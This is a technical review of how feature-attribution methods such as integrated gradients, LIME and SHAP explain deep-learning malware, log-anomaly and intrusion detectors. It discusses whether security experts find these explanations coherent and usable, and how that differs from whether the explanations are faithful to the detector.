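# Explanations of deep-learning security detectors: whether analysts can use them and whether they agree with expert knowledge

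## Detectors, feature attributions and the work of security analysts

A security detector is a trained model that labels a file, a log sequence, a network flow or a piece of code as malicious, vulnerable or benign. Many detectors are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. They usually output only a score, and the analyst still has to decide how to respond to the alert. Explanation tools add a list of the input features that most influenced the score. Whether security experts understand these lists, find them useful and consider them sensible depends partly on how the scores are computed and partly on what the experts already know and need to find out.

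### A detector for malicious PDFs

A PDF file is a collection of objects such as pages, fonts, images and streams (blocks of stored data). One kind of attack combines an /OpenAction entry, which triggers an action when someone opens the document, with JavaScript stored in a stream. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) dissects such a file and notes that benign PDFs can also contain JavaScript, so a rule that flags every script would flag harmless documents.

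Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt a detector that learns from data to distinguish malicious PDFs from benign ones. Without running the document, a parser turns it into 135 features, such as `count_js` (how often a JavaScript keyword occurs), `pos_image_avg` (the average position of images in the file) and `len_stream_avg` (the average length of the streams). The researchers mapped each feature to 0 or 1 and fed the results to a network with two hidden layers of 200 nodes each, whose output serves as the probability that the file is malicious. They trained the network on three quarters of a set of 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious PDFs, and it classified 99.4% of the remaining quarter correctly. Features of this type are still in use. *PDFInspect* (2026) lists counts of objects, pages, streams and fonts, the positions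 of /JavaScript and /OpenAction, and the entropy of objects, which measures how random their bytes look.

A linear detector needs no special explanation method, because its score is a sum of weights times feature values, and each product is that feature's contribution. The PDF network has about 67,000 weights between its input and its second hidden layer, and none of them alone gives the contribution of `count_js`. Each feature feeds all 200 nodes of the first layer, each of those feeds all 200 nodes of the second, and each node applies a non-linear function to its sum. The same change in `count_js` can therefore move the score a lot in one file and not at all in another, depending on the other 134 feature values.

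### How attribution methods compute their scores

An attribution is a list of scores for a single verdict, one per input feature, measuring how much each feature pushed the detector towards that verdict. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it formally. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a "baseline" x′, which is an input that represents the absence of evidence, the attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. When F(x) is the probability that the input is malicious, a positive aᵢ counts towards "malicious" and a negative one counts against it.

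Occlusion is the simplest way to get such numbers. Replace one feature with its baseline value, run the detector again and record the change:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion comes from image recognition, where *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of a picture with a grey square while monitoring the classifier's output. It needs one extra run per feature and no access to the network's weights. It handles redundant features poorly. If either of two features would be enough to classify the file as malicious, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

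Gradient methods do need the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the input:

aᵢ = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A common variant multiplies it by xᵢ. Gradient attribution fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to x, even though it is the function's only input.

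Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual file). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the detector's output for the file and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

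LIME treats the detector as a black box and fits a simpler model around the one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the input by switching random subsets of its features off, collect the detector's score for each copy, and look for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. z is a copy in the detector's own features, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros for "on" and "off". π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) gives more weight to copies close to the original, where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by allowing at most K non-zero weights. The weights of g are the attribution. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores, and someone also has to choose σ.

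SHAP borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the score as the payout:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected score when feature i is also known. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over all orders in which the features could be added. The values φᵢ sum to the difference between the file's score and the average score E[F(z)], called the base value. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this additive attribution has that property, satisfies consistency,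 and assigns zero to missing features. The PDF detector's 135 features have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ subsets, too many to compute the sum exactly, so software approximates it by sampling.

There are two ways to calculate "the expected score when only some features are known". One is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. The other, the conditional version, is to draw them from files that share the known values, which can credit a feature that the detector ignores. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this for two features. Suppose a detector uses only `count_js`, but files with a high `count_js` also tend to have a high `count_javascript`. Learning that `count_javascript` is high raises the expected score, so it receives a share of the credit. That credit may be useful for understanding the data, but it doesn't describe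 what the detector computes.

A toy detector makes the differences easier to see. Let it have two features, each 1 if the file contains the keyword in question and 0 if not, and let the score be min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that either keyword suffices for a score of 1. For a file with both keywords the methods give:

| Method | `count_js` | `count_javascript` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 0 | 0 |
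| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four on/off combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, unknown features set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME's fitted line has an intercept of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for this file instead of the true score of 1. As its neighbourhood narrows, its two weights shrink towards zero and it ends up agreeing with occlusion. Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it evenly. They call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

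These older methods are still standard. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, uses gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME for comparison. It also converts all scores to absolute values, which is convenient but removes the distinction between evidence for a verdict and evidence against it.

### Why the baseline matters

Every method above except the plain gradient needs a baseline, meaning values that represent absent features. For images, the usual choice is a black picture. For a PDF, the obvious choice is a row of zeros, which would describe a document with no pages, no objects and no length. No such document exists, but that alone does not rule out the baseline, since Sundararajan and colleagues use an equally impossible all-zero input for text. They ask for a baseline that scores close to zero and carries no signal of its own. If a row of zeros scored 0.4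 on the PDF detector, the attributions for a file scoring 0.99 would account for only the 0.59 difference.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula for integrated gradients into two factors, the distance between input and baseline and the accumulated gradients. When a feature has the same value in the file and in the baseline, the first factor is zero and so is the feature's score. An all-zero baseline therefore cannot show that the absence of something counted as evidence. If a file looks suspicious because it contains no fonts, the missing fonts get a score of zero, whereas a baseline built from typical benign documents would reveal their effect.

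The choice of baseline can also change the sign of an attribution. For a linear detector with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP value is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's difference from its average. If a version of the PDF detector keeps raw counts and gives `count_js` a weight of 0.1, a file with two scripts scores +0.2 for that feature against a baseline of zero, and −0.1 against a collection whose files average three. Both scores are correct, because the first compares the file with a document that has no scripts and the second compares it with the collection average. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses the assumptions implicit in each choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports from earlier work that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree on the sign for most features of the same input. The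 2026 paper classes this as a failure only when researchers hide the baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. The first condition will often hold for an analyst who sees a coloured bar and no mention of a baseline.

### Who receives the explanations

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), separates model users, who act on a detector's output, from model designers, who build and check it. Typically, only the designers are experts in machine learning. Of the 75 studies in the survey's sample, 58% aimed to assist users, but researchers evaluated explanations with user studies in only 14% of cases.

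Many model users work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, and most of their work is triage, which means quickly deciding whether an alert deserves further investigation. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) describes triage as choosing what to escalate under limited capacity, where a needless escalation delays a more serious case, and wrongly escalating an alert has different consequences from wrongly dismissing one. On this view, a correct label is only part of what analysts need, because they must also weigh each alert against the others.

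Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe analysts' daily routine in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university's security operations centre during 14 months of fieldwork. For a typical alert, they checked threat-intelligence services to see whether an outside address was known to be malicious, searched the central log system for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified that machine in an address register, and looked up its owner in a device portal. They spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether the alert was an intrusion or a harmless event that had triggered a rule took a small fraction of the time and drew on local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts. A feature attribution contains none of this local knowledge, and the analyst remains responsible for closing the ticket.

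Malware analysts work more slowly and go deeper. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for about an hour each. Participants had six years of experience on average, and most handled between 5 and 20 samples a week. The researchers sorted 20 of them into three tiers by what they extract from a sample:

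- One analyst collected simple identifiers (file hashes, domain names, IP addresses) in order to block known malware.
- Twelve looked for potentially malicious activity on the machine and the network, to write detection signatures, group samples into families or report on what a sample can do.
- Seven reconstructed the tactics and techniques behind whole attack campaigns.

Analysts first decide which samples to examine. They check each new sample against known indicators and give lower priority to variants of familiar malware. Ten of the participants prioritised newer samples. In the most common workflow, analysts then scan the readable text in the file, run the sample in a sealed-off environment, and examine the code if running it doesn't reveal its behaviour. They check whether the program drops files, changes the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings), or contacts a server,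 and by which protocol. They also check whether it can log keystrokes or take screenshots.

Answering these questions takes knowledge that is hard to write down as a list of features. Malware often hides its code by encryption, and some samples stay inactive unless the machine has a particular language, time zone or set of documents, so analysts have to know which conditions a sample requires. They also have to know what normal activity looks like. One participant warned that "You can't just put it in a sandbox and take all the results", because much of the recorded activity is ordinary behaviour of Windows or of Adobe's software. The same applies to the PDF detector, where a feature can be rare, or new to the analyst, and still be harmless.

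Unlike analysts, model maintainers, whom Nadeem and colleagues call designers, train and update the detector. They use explanations to find out why it misclassified something or to check whether it relies on meaningful features. Their main worry is shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the malicious behaviour. An attribution that exposes a shortcut is a success for the maintainer, but an analyst learns from it only that the alert may be unreliable and still has to investigate the file.

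### Low-level features and behaviours

The mismatch between attributions and analysts' questions starts with the features in the training data. Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed the datasets that researchers use to train malware detectors and found mostly syntactic features, such as byte counts, file headers and histograms. These describe a program's form, whereas analysts reason about its semantics, meaning what it does when it runs. Smith and colleagues call this difference a semantic gap and say it exists partly because syntactic features are much easier to extract from a million files.

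A high entropy value, for example, suggests compressed or encrypted content. Malware authors encrypt their code to hide it, but ordinary software also contains compressed data. Most of an analyst's work is getting from "this section has high entropy" to "this program steals passwords" by unpacking the code, running it, and seeing which files it opens and where it sends them. An attribution that ranks the entropy value first can be entirely right about the detector without reducing this work. `pos_image_avg` is even less closely tied to behaviour. `count_js` is more closely tied, because scripts can carry out an attack, but it doesn't show what the script does.

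LIME can explain a detector using features other than the detector's own inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a text classifier in terms of words even when the model itself works on less readable numbers. A tool could in principle switch "the script that runs on opening" on and off as a single unit, but somebody would have to define such units for malware. The parser also often discards information earlier, when it reduces a file to counts, and no explanation method can recover a behaviour that is missing from the detector's input.

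Smith and colleagues' own case study shows how this goes wrong. They trained a model to recognise registry entries that malware uses to restart itself with the computer. At first they labelled entries found on many machines as benign and entries modified by malware as malicious, and the model reached an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malicious entry above a random benign one; 0.5 is guessing.) They found that the widespread entries mostly pointed to system folders and the malicious ones to user and program folders. Just checking for the absence of the words "windows", "system" or "program" gave an AUC of 0.85. The labelling had led the model to learn folder locations as a shortcut. When the researchers instead labelled as benign every entry that malware had not modified, the model scored 0.96 and the word check fell to 0.53. They had also compressed more than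 12,000 path terms into weighted mixtures before training. An attribution over the model's inputs would therefore have ranked mixtures of folder names, and even a maintainer would have had trouble spotting the problem from that list.

### Terms for judging an explanation

Research on the quality of such lists uses four recurring terms, most of which have several names. Coherence, also called plausibility or alignment with human explanations, is the degree to which an explanation agrees with experts' knowledge of the domain. Faithfulness, also called fidelity or (by Warnecke and colleagues) descriptive accuracy, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the detector computes. Although coherence and faithfulness are judged by different standards, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) suggest a link between them in *SoK*, a second survey with that title, after showing attributions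 for a PDF detector to a malware expert. Stability is the degree to which a method gives the same explanation when run again on the same input or on a nearly identical one; for nearly identical inputs, Bhusal and colleagues also call it continuity. Actionability, which they treat as a matter of usability, is the degree to which an explanation helps its user decide what to do next.

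## Expert reviews of attributions for three detectors

The malware expert reviewed the PDF detector as part of a broader evaluation by Bhusal and colleagues. They applied nine explanation methods to three security problems in the 2023 version of their survey: anomalies in system logs, malicious PDFs, and adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them). They ran computational tests on the attributions and interviewed security experts about them. To their knowledge, nobody in security had analysed usability this way before.

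### Criteria and ratings

Their human evaluation has four criteria. Two describe the explanation: how much expertise a user needs to understand it, and its type, which may be a list of scores, a decision rule or a comparison with a similar input that gets the opposite verdict. The other two are coherence and actionability, which they rated as follows:

| Case | Coherence | Actionability |
| --- | --- | --- |
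| Log anomalies | low | low |
| PDF malware | medium | low to medium |
| Adversarial images | low | low |

Each rating covers a whole case, although the methods within a case often gave very different answers. The "medium" rating for PDF malware averages over some lists the expert accepted and others the expert would have discarded.

### Log anomalies

The log detector follows an earlier design, DeepLog, in learning which message normally comes next in a log. It reads ten events, predicts the eleventh, and raises an alert if the actual event doesn't fit the prediction. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Bhusal and colleagues trained it on normal logs from the Hadoop distributed file system, which stores data in blocks across many machines. The full dataset has 11.2 million entries of 29 types from 200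 rented Amazon machines, and Hadoop experts labelled 2.9% of the entries as anomalies. In testing, 95.28% of the detector's alerts were real anomalies, and it caught 93.37% of the anomalies.

In the example for the expert, the ten events were 4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6, 10, and the next event was 9. Event 4 means a machine has started to receive a block. Event 10 means the process acknowledging the incoming data is shutting down. Events 6, 7, 9 and 13 report exceptions or interruptions.

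*Poster* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work, shows the conflicting weights that seven methods gave to these ten events. The expert, who had ten years of experience with network log anomalies, was surprised that event 4 ranked high and had expected event 10. The expert also wanted a confidence level for the ranking, and asked whether the problem was with the model or with the explanation method.

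The surprise is understandable, because an ordinary write begins with receiving a block. But a network that predicts the next event could depend heavily on event 4, since the arrival of a block narrows down what should follow. A high score for event 4 would then be faithful but incoherent. The expert's choice of event 10 isn't obvious either, because six of the ten messages record a problem and event 10 isn't one of them.

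It's also unclear how much security knowledge this example requires. The messages describe a failing file transfer, which a faulty disk or network could cause as easily as an intruder. The poster's table presents it as a "malicious event", but the dataset's labels only separate normal from anomalous.

### How DeepAID reaches a different answer

The survey also ran *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) on this sequence. A detector trained only on normal data has never learned what an attack looks like, so DeepAID explains why the detector did not classify an input as normal. It searches for a similar input that the detector does classify as normal, and the differences between the two are the explanation.

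For a row of features x°, DeepAID looks for the reference x* that minimises

‖x* − x°‖₂ + λ‖x* − x°‖₀, subject to E(x*) < t

The first term is the distance between the reference and the anomaly. The second, weighted by λ, counts the features that differ. E is the detector's anomaly score and t is its alarm threshold, so the constraint requires the detector to accept the reference as normal. Minimising the feature count exactly is computationally intractable, so DeepAID alternates between adjusting the reference by gradient steps and resetting all but the most influential features to their original values.

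Logs need an extra step, because the detector judges the last event in the light of the earlier ones, and either could be at fault:

1. DeepAID measures how much small changes to the earlier events would help to make the sequence normal.
2. It checks whether the detector strongly expected some other last event, by default with a probability above 0.3.
3. If changing the earlier events would hardly help and the detector did strongly expect something else, DeepAID blames the last event and replaces it with the most probable one.
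4. Otherwise it keeps the last event and changes earlier ones until the detector finds the last event probable enough.

Han and colleagues give an example of each outcome. In one sequence, DeepAID replaced the final message, "Failed to transfer block", with a message that the responder was terminating. In the other, it replaced the first message, an update to the file system's map of blocks, with "Receiving block". They suggest the second sequence was anomalous because the map changed without any preceding block operation. This isn't an explicit rule, and they say a domain expert would have to analyse it.

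On the sequence from the survey, DeepAID singled out the final event, event 9 (an exception), and replaced it with event 1, "Verification succeeded". In an early version of the paper, Bhusal and colleagues contrast this with LIME, which gave most weight to events 10 and 7, and conclude that the methods are not uniform. Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up, because LIME scores the ten events that the detector reads and so can't select the eleventh, whereas DeepAID can. DeepAID's explanation sounds more actionable because it gives an analyst only one event to inspect, but "Verification succeeded" is a strange event to expect after six error messages. The network was trained on normal logs, which probably contain few such runs, so its prediction here may mean little.

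Han and colleagues also pair explanations with a column headed "Expert's understanding". They use Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes more than 100 statistics from network traffic. For a scan of the local network, DeepAID picked out the large number of packets from one machine and their nearly constant length. Both appear in the expert column as signs of scanning. But the operator in this example is assumed to know already what the attack was, which makes it much easier to find a list of statistics sensible than it would be during triage.

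Their most useful example is an explanation that made no sense as a description of an attack but led them to a fault in the detector. For some false alarms, DeepAID highlighted correlation and covariance features with values around 10²⁸, which no expert would accept for a correlation. The normal reference had values of 1 or 10. The researchers examined Kitsune's code, found that it approximated these statistics, and replaced the approximation with an exact calculation. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell by 0.17%.

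### Malicious PDFs

The PDF detector, which resembles the one by Warnecke and colleagues and uses the same kind of 135 features, had an accuracy of 0.996. The reviewer had ten years of experience building malware defences. Bhusal and colleagues report in the poster that this expert would accept only a method that ranked the average image position, `pos_image_avg`, first, followed by `pos_image_max` and `pos_image_min`. The expert also wanted to know why the methods had ranked certain features highest.

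The poster lists the top ten features for each of six methods on a set of malicious PDFs. Two of the methods, DeepLIFT and GradientShap, are new here. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. GradientShap approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients between the input and randomly chosen baselines. The table below gives the ranks of the three image-position features and the JavaScript counts (`count_js`, `count_javascript` and `count_js_obs`), along with the poster's faithfulness scores, which exist for four of the six methods. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the importance of features and the effect that removing them has on the detector's output, so higher is better.

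| Method | Highest-ranked feature | Ranks of image positions | Ranks of JavaScript counts | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | `count_stream_diff` | none in top ten | 2, 4 | 0.105 |
| Gradient × input | `pos_eof_min` | 2, 3, 4 | none in top ten | 0.668 |
| Integrated gradients | `pos_image_avg` | 1, 2, 3 | none in top ten | 0.777 |
| DeepLIFT | `pos_image_avg` | 1, 2, 3 | none in top ten | not given |
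| GradientShap | `pos_box_max` | 7, 10 | none in top ten | not given |
| LIME | `count_js` | none in top ten | 1, 8, 10 | 0.217 |

Only integrated gradients and DeepLIFT pass the expert's test. Their top-ten lists are identical, including the order, and contain neither `count_action` nor any JavaScript count. Yet in the early version of their paper, Bhusal and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a relative of LIME that allows for dependent features) on a single malicious PDF and found that only `count_action` and `count_javascript` appeared on all three lists. They called these common features "significant determinants of PDF malware".

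The methods that are most coherent by the expert's standard are among the least coherent by the researchers' standard, and vice versa. Both standards are reasonable. JavaScript counts are natural evidence for someone who wants to know what a file does. Image positions are only remotely tied to behaviour, but they may separate malicious from benign files very well, for instance if malicious PDFs tend to contain few images. Someone who builds defences might know and value such regularities, while someone investigating a single file might call the same feature a shortcut. Claims about "agreement with expert knowledge" therefore need to specify which expert is meant and what that knowledge is about.

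The expert's standard wasn't entirely fixed either. Despite insisting on image positions, the expert found one unexpected feature in the SHAP list interesting. If coherence means agreement with what experts already know, an explanation is marked down for teaching them something. However, *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* points out that SHAP scores need not correspond to malicious behaviour, so an interesting feature isn't necessarily part of the attack.

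The absence of JavaScript counts from the top ten features doesn't prove that integrated gradients misdescribed the detector. The detector may have relied more on image positions. Or it may have used several overlapping JavaScript features. Integrated gradients would then divide the credit among them, as in the toy example with two keywords, so each could miss the top ten even if they mattered a lot together. A top-ten list can't distinguish these cases, but adding up the scores of related features before ranking them would help.

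### Adversarial images

For images, the explanations were heat maps showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. The two interviews in the poster concern logs and PDFs, so it offers less evidence for the low ratings for images. Those ratings are still plausible, because an attacker who alters an image this way tries to make the change too small to notice, and experts have no established knowledge of which pixels should matter.

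Bhusal and colleagues found a use for these attributions that doesn't require anyone to understand them. Their tool PASA adds noise to an image and measures how much the prediction and the integrated-gradients attribution change. It learns the normal range of both changes from unaltered images and rejects inputs whose changes fall outside it. PASA improved on earlier unsupervised detectors by an average of 14% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. Its performance dropped by 25–30% when the researchers also attacked the attribution method. So heat maps with low coherence still carried information about how the classifier responded to its input.

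### The claim about poor coherence

Bhusal and colleagues conclude from the experts' reactions that explanation methods must improve in quality and agree better with expert knowledge. They add that poor coherence may produce explanations with "little applicability to the DL [deep learning] model's decision-making process". This claim goes beyond usability by linking experts' opinions of an explanation to whether it describes the detector. Whether that link holds is a separate question from whether the experts were dissatisfied.

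The interviews are relevant only to the first half of the claim. Two experienced experts found some attributions surprising or unhelpful, but neither could see what the detector computed. Both asked whether the inconsistency came from the model or from the explanation method, and in the poster Bhusal and colleagues leave this open for the PDF features. They mention `keywords_num`, which the gradient method ranks eighth even though it doesn't indicate malice. If the detector uses that feature, the attribution correctly includes it.

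The faithfulness scores bear on the second half of the claim, but they can be compared with an expert's preferences only in the PDF case. The claim appears to hold by the expert's standard, since integrated gradients, which the expert accepted, scored 0.777, while LIME and the plain gradient, which rank no image position in their top tens, scored 0.217 and 0.105. The pattern reverses if JavaScript counts are the standard, because only LIME and the plain gradient list them. Four scores for one detector would be weak evidence in any case, and here even the direction of the relationship depends on whose knowledge is used as the standard.

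The survey also finds that computational metrics alone can mislead, because explanation methods can assign high importance to irrelevant features. "Irrelevant" could mean irrelevant to the attack or to the detector. An expert can recognise features that are irrelevant to the attack, but finding those that are irrelevant to the detector requires experiments on the detector.

### What single interviews can establish

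In each interview, one expert reviewed finished tables, with no alert to close or file to investigate. Nobody measured whether an attribution changed a decision or saved time. The low ratings for actionability are therefore judgements about how useful the lists would be. An analyst with the original file might have found a use for a feature name that meant little in a table, and an analyst under time pressure might have ignored an explanation that looked sensible in an interview.

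In the early version of their paper, Bhusal and colleagues described a stronger test, an "application-grounded" evaluation, in which researchers build the explanation method into analysts' workflow and observe whether trust, efficiency and decisions improve. The interviews fall well short of that, but they did produce specific complaints, such as the missing confidence levels and the missing reasons for a ranking, that a metric would not have revealed. One interview can show that an experienced person objects to an attribution, but not how common the objection is. Even if the only expert interviewed objects, that result is statistically compatible with just a few percent of the profession objecting.

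Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, knew of no other study in which an expert had evaluated explanations of malware detectors, and they noted that this study had a sample size of one. They also describe a problem that larger samples wouldn't solve, which is that attributions are continuous, while people tend to mark a feature as important or not. If a method gives the permission to send text messages a score of 0.8 and a function for opening web connections 0.2, most people could label the first important and the second unimportant. It's not obvious how to label a score of 0.6, and the choice of threshold can decide whether an attribution agrees with the expert.

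### Expert reviews since then

A later study fixed its standard separately from the attributions. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, worked with the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. Analysts there named five features that determine whether a network alert matters:

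- the identity of the rule that raised it,
- how often that rule fires per day,
- how similar the group of alerts is to others,
- how common the rule is among those other alerts,
- whether a clustering algorithm had labelled the group an outlier.

The researchers trained an LSTM on 20,000 groups of real alerts and explained its outputs with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They compared the explanations with the analysts' list and report strong alignment, though the order of the features varied between methods.

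This result is much more favourable than the ratings by Bhusal and colleagues, probably in large part because of the features. Analysts already think about how often a rule fires, but not about the average position of images in a PDF. The clustering algorithm's verdict was also one of the detector's inputs, so part of the classification was already done. People had labelled each group of alerts in the training data as important or irrelevant, and if they used the same five features to decide, a detector that learned their labels well would have to pick up those features too. The study shows that attributions can recover analysts' criteria when the data contain them, but not that analysts make better decisions when they receive the attributions.

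Another way to avoid relying on a single expert is to use a written standard instead of people. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) derives the expected features for each type of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its defensive counterpart, D3FEND. It then compares them with the top features of each explanation on a public intrusion dataset. Others can inspect this standard and easily reuse it, but someone still has to decide which traffic statistics correspond to which technique.

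The newest reviews mostly ask people to rate written explanations. For *ExAI5G* (2026), two experts in network security and intrusion detection scored 20 explanations by language models on four scales, including actionability and faithfulness. That is twice as many experts per case as before, but unless they also test the detector, they can judge only whether an explanation sounds faithful. In *LogSemFuse* (2026), participants compared two written explanations for each log anomaly. They rated the new system's explanations 4.35 out of 5 for clarity, against 3.07 for those a language model had written directly, and also scored them about a point or more higher for logical coherence and technical soundness. These scores compare one text with another, so they don't show whether either would have satisfied the expert who wondered about event 4.

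## What agreement with expert knowledge does and does not show about a detector

Bhusal and colleagues claim that poorly coherent explanations may have "little applicability" to a detector's decisions. This could mean that the explanations are unfaithful, listing features the detector didn't use or omitting features it did use. It could also mean that people can't apply them, so an analyst who has read the list still can't predict how the detector will label a similar file, check whether a verdict deserves trust, or tell a model maintainer what to correct. The definition of coherence doesn't refer to the detector, so any link between coherence and the detector's decisions needs separate evidence.

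An explanation can help its users without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical tool that highlights words to explain a text classifier. The tool highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust verdicts with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. An explanation can also be faithful without being usable, as would be the case for a list of 135 exact scores for features named f1 to f135.

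Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feature a is a signing artefact (a trace that one particular code-signing tool leaves in a file), b is a call to a function that records keystrokes, and c is contact with a newly registered domain. The detector computes

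score = 2.0a + 0.5b + 0.3c − 1

and labels the file malicious if the score is positive. A file with all three features scores 1.8.

Because the detector is linear, occlusion, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign 2.0 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.3 to c when zero stands for "absent". Removing a lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the verdict to benign. Removing both b and c leaves a score of 1.0, so the verdict stays malicious.

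An expert who marks the evidence of malice would probably choose b and c, since a program that steals passwords might well record keystrokes and send them to a new domain, while the artefact, a, doesn't do anything. The expert would therefore prefer an explanation that lists only b and c to one that ranks a first, even though a is the feature that decided the detector's output.

The coherent explanation is unfaithful because b and c never decide the verdict. The score is at least 1.0 when a is present and at most −0.2 when it is absent, so the verdict depends on a alone across all eight possible files. The explanation is also useless for prediction, because any rule based only on b and c would be right for exactly four of the eight files.

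A different baseline can make the attribution coherent without changing the detector. Suppose SHAP compares the file with a malware collection in which 90% of files have a, 10% have b and 10% have c. If the features are independent, SHAP's formula for linear detectors gives 0.2 for a, 0.45 for b and 0.27 for c, so the expert's two features now come first. These numbers are correct, but they explain why the file scores higher than other malware, not why the detector flagged it.

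### Possible causes of a mismatch

An expert may reject an attribution for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method is unfaithful | Remove the top-ranked features and rerun the detector | The score changes much less than the attribution implies |
| The detector relies on a shortcut | Run the detector on files where the feature and malice no longer go together | The detector's errors follow the feature |
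| The detector relies on a real sign that the expert didn't know | Run the detector on files from new sources and later periods, and find out why malware has the feature | The feature keeps predicting malice, for a reason that someone can state |
| The expert can't read the feature | Keep the scores but describe the features in the expert's terms | The expert accepts the same attribution |

The removal test should come first, because there is little point in asking whether a feature is a shortcut if the detector doesn't use it. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two standard versions. Comprehensiveness measures how much the detector's confidence falls when the listed features are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those features are kept. A faithful list should produce a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second. In the worked example, removing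 feature a lowers confidence by 2.0 points, and keeping only a lowers it by 0.8. For the pair b and c, the falls are 0.8 and 2.0, so a does better than the expert's pair on both measures. The test doesn't require an expert. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that all such tests are proxies with their own assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

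Once a removal test has shown that the detector uses the feature, a shortcut is the next possibility to check. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a data artefact as a label y and an attribute value a for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

The formula means that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A keylogging call also satisfies it, so someone with domain knowledge still has to decide which attributes are part of an attack. *UNMASK* also separates the artefacts in the data from the smaller set that the trained model relies on. Finding the signing artefact in most of the training malware therefore shows a maintainer only that the detector could have learned it.

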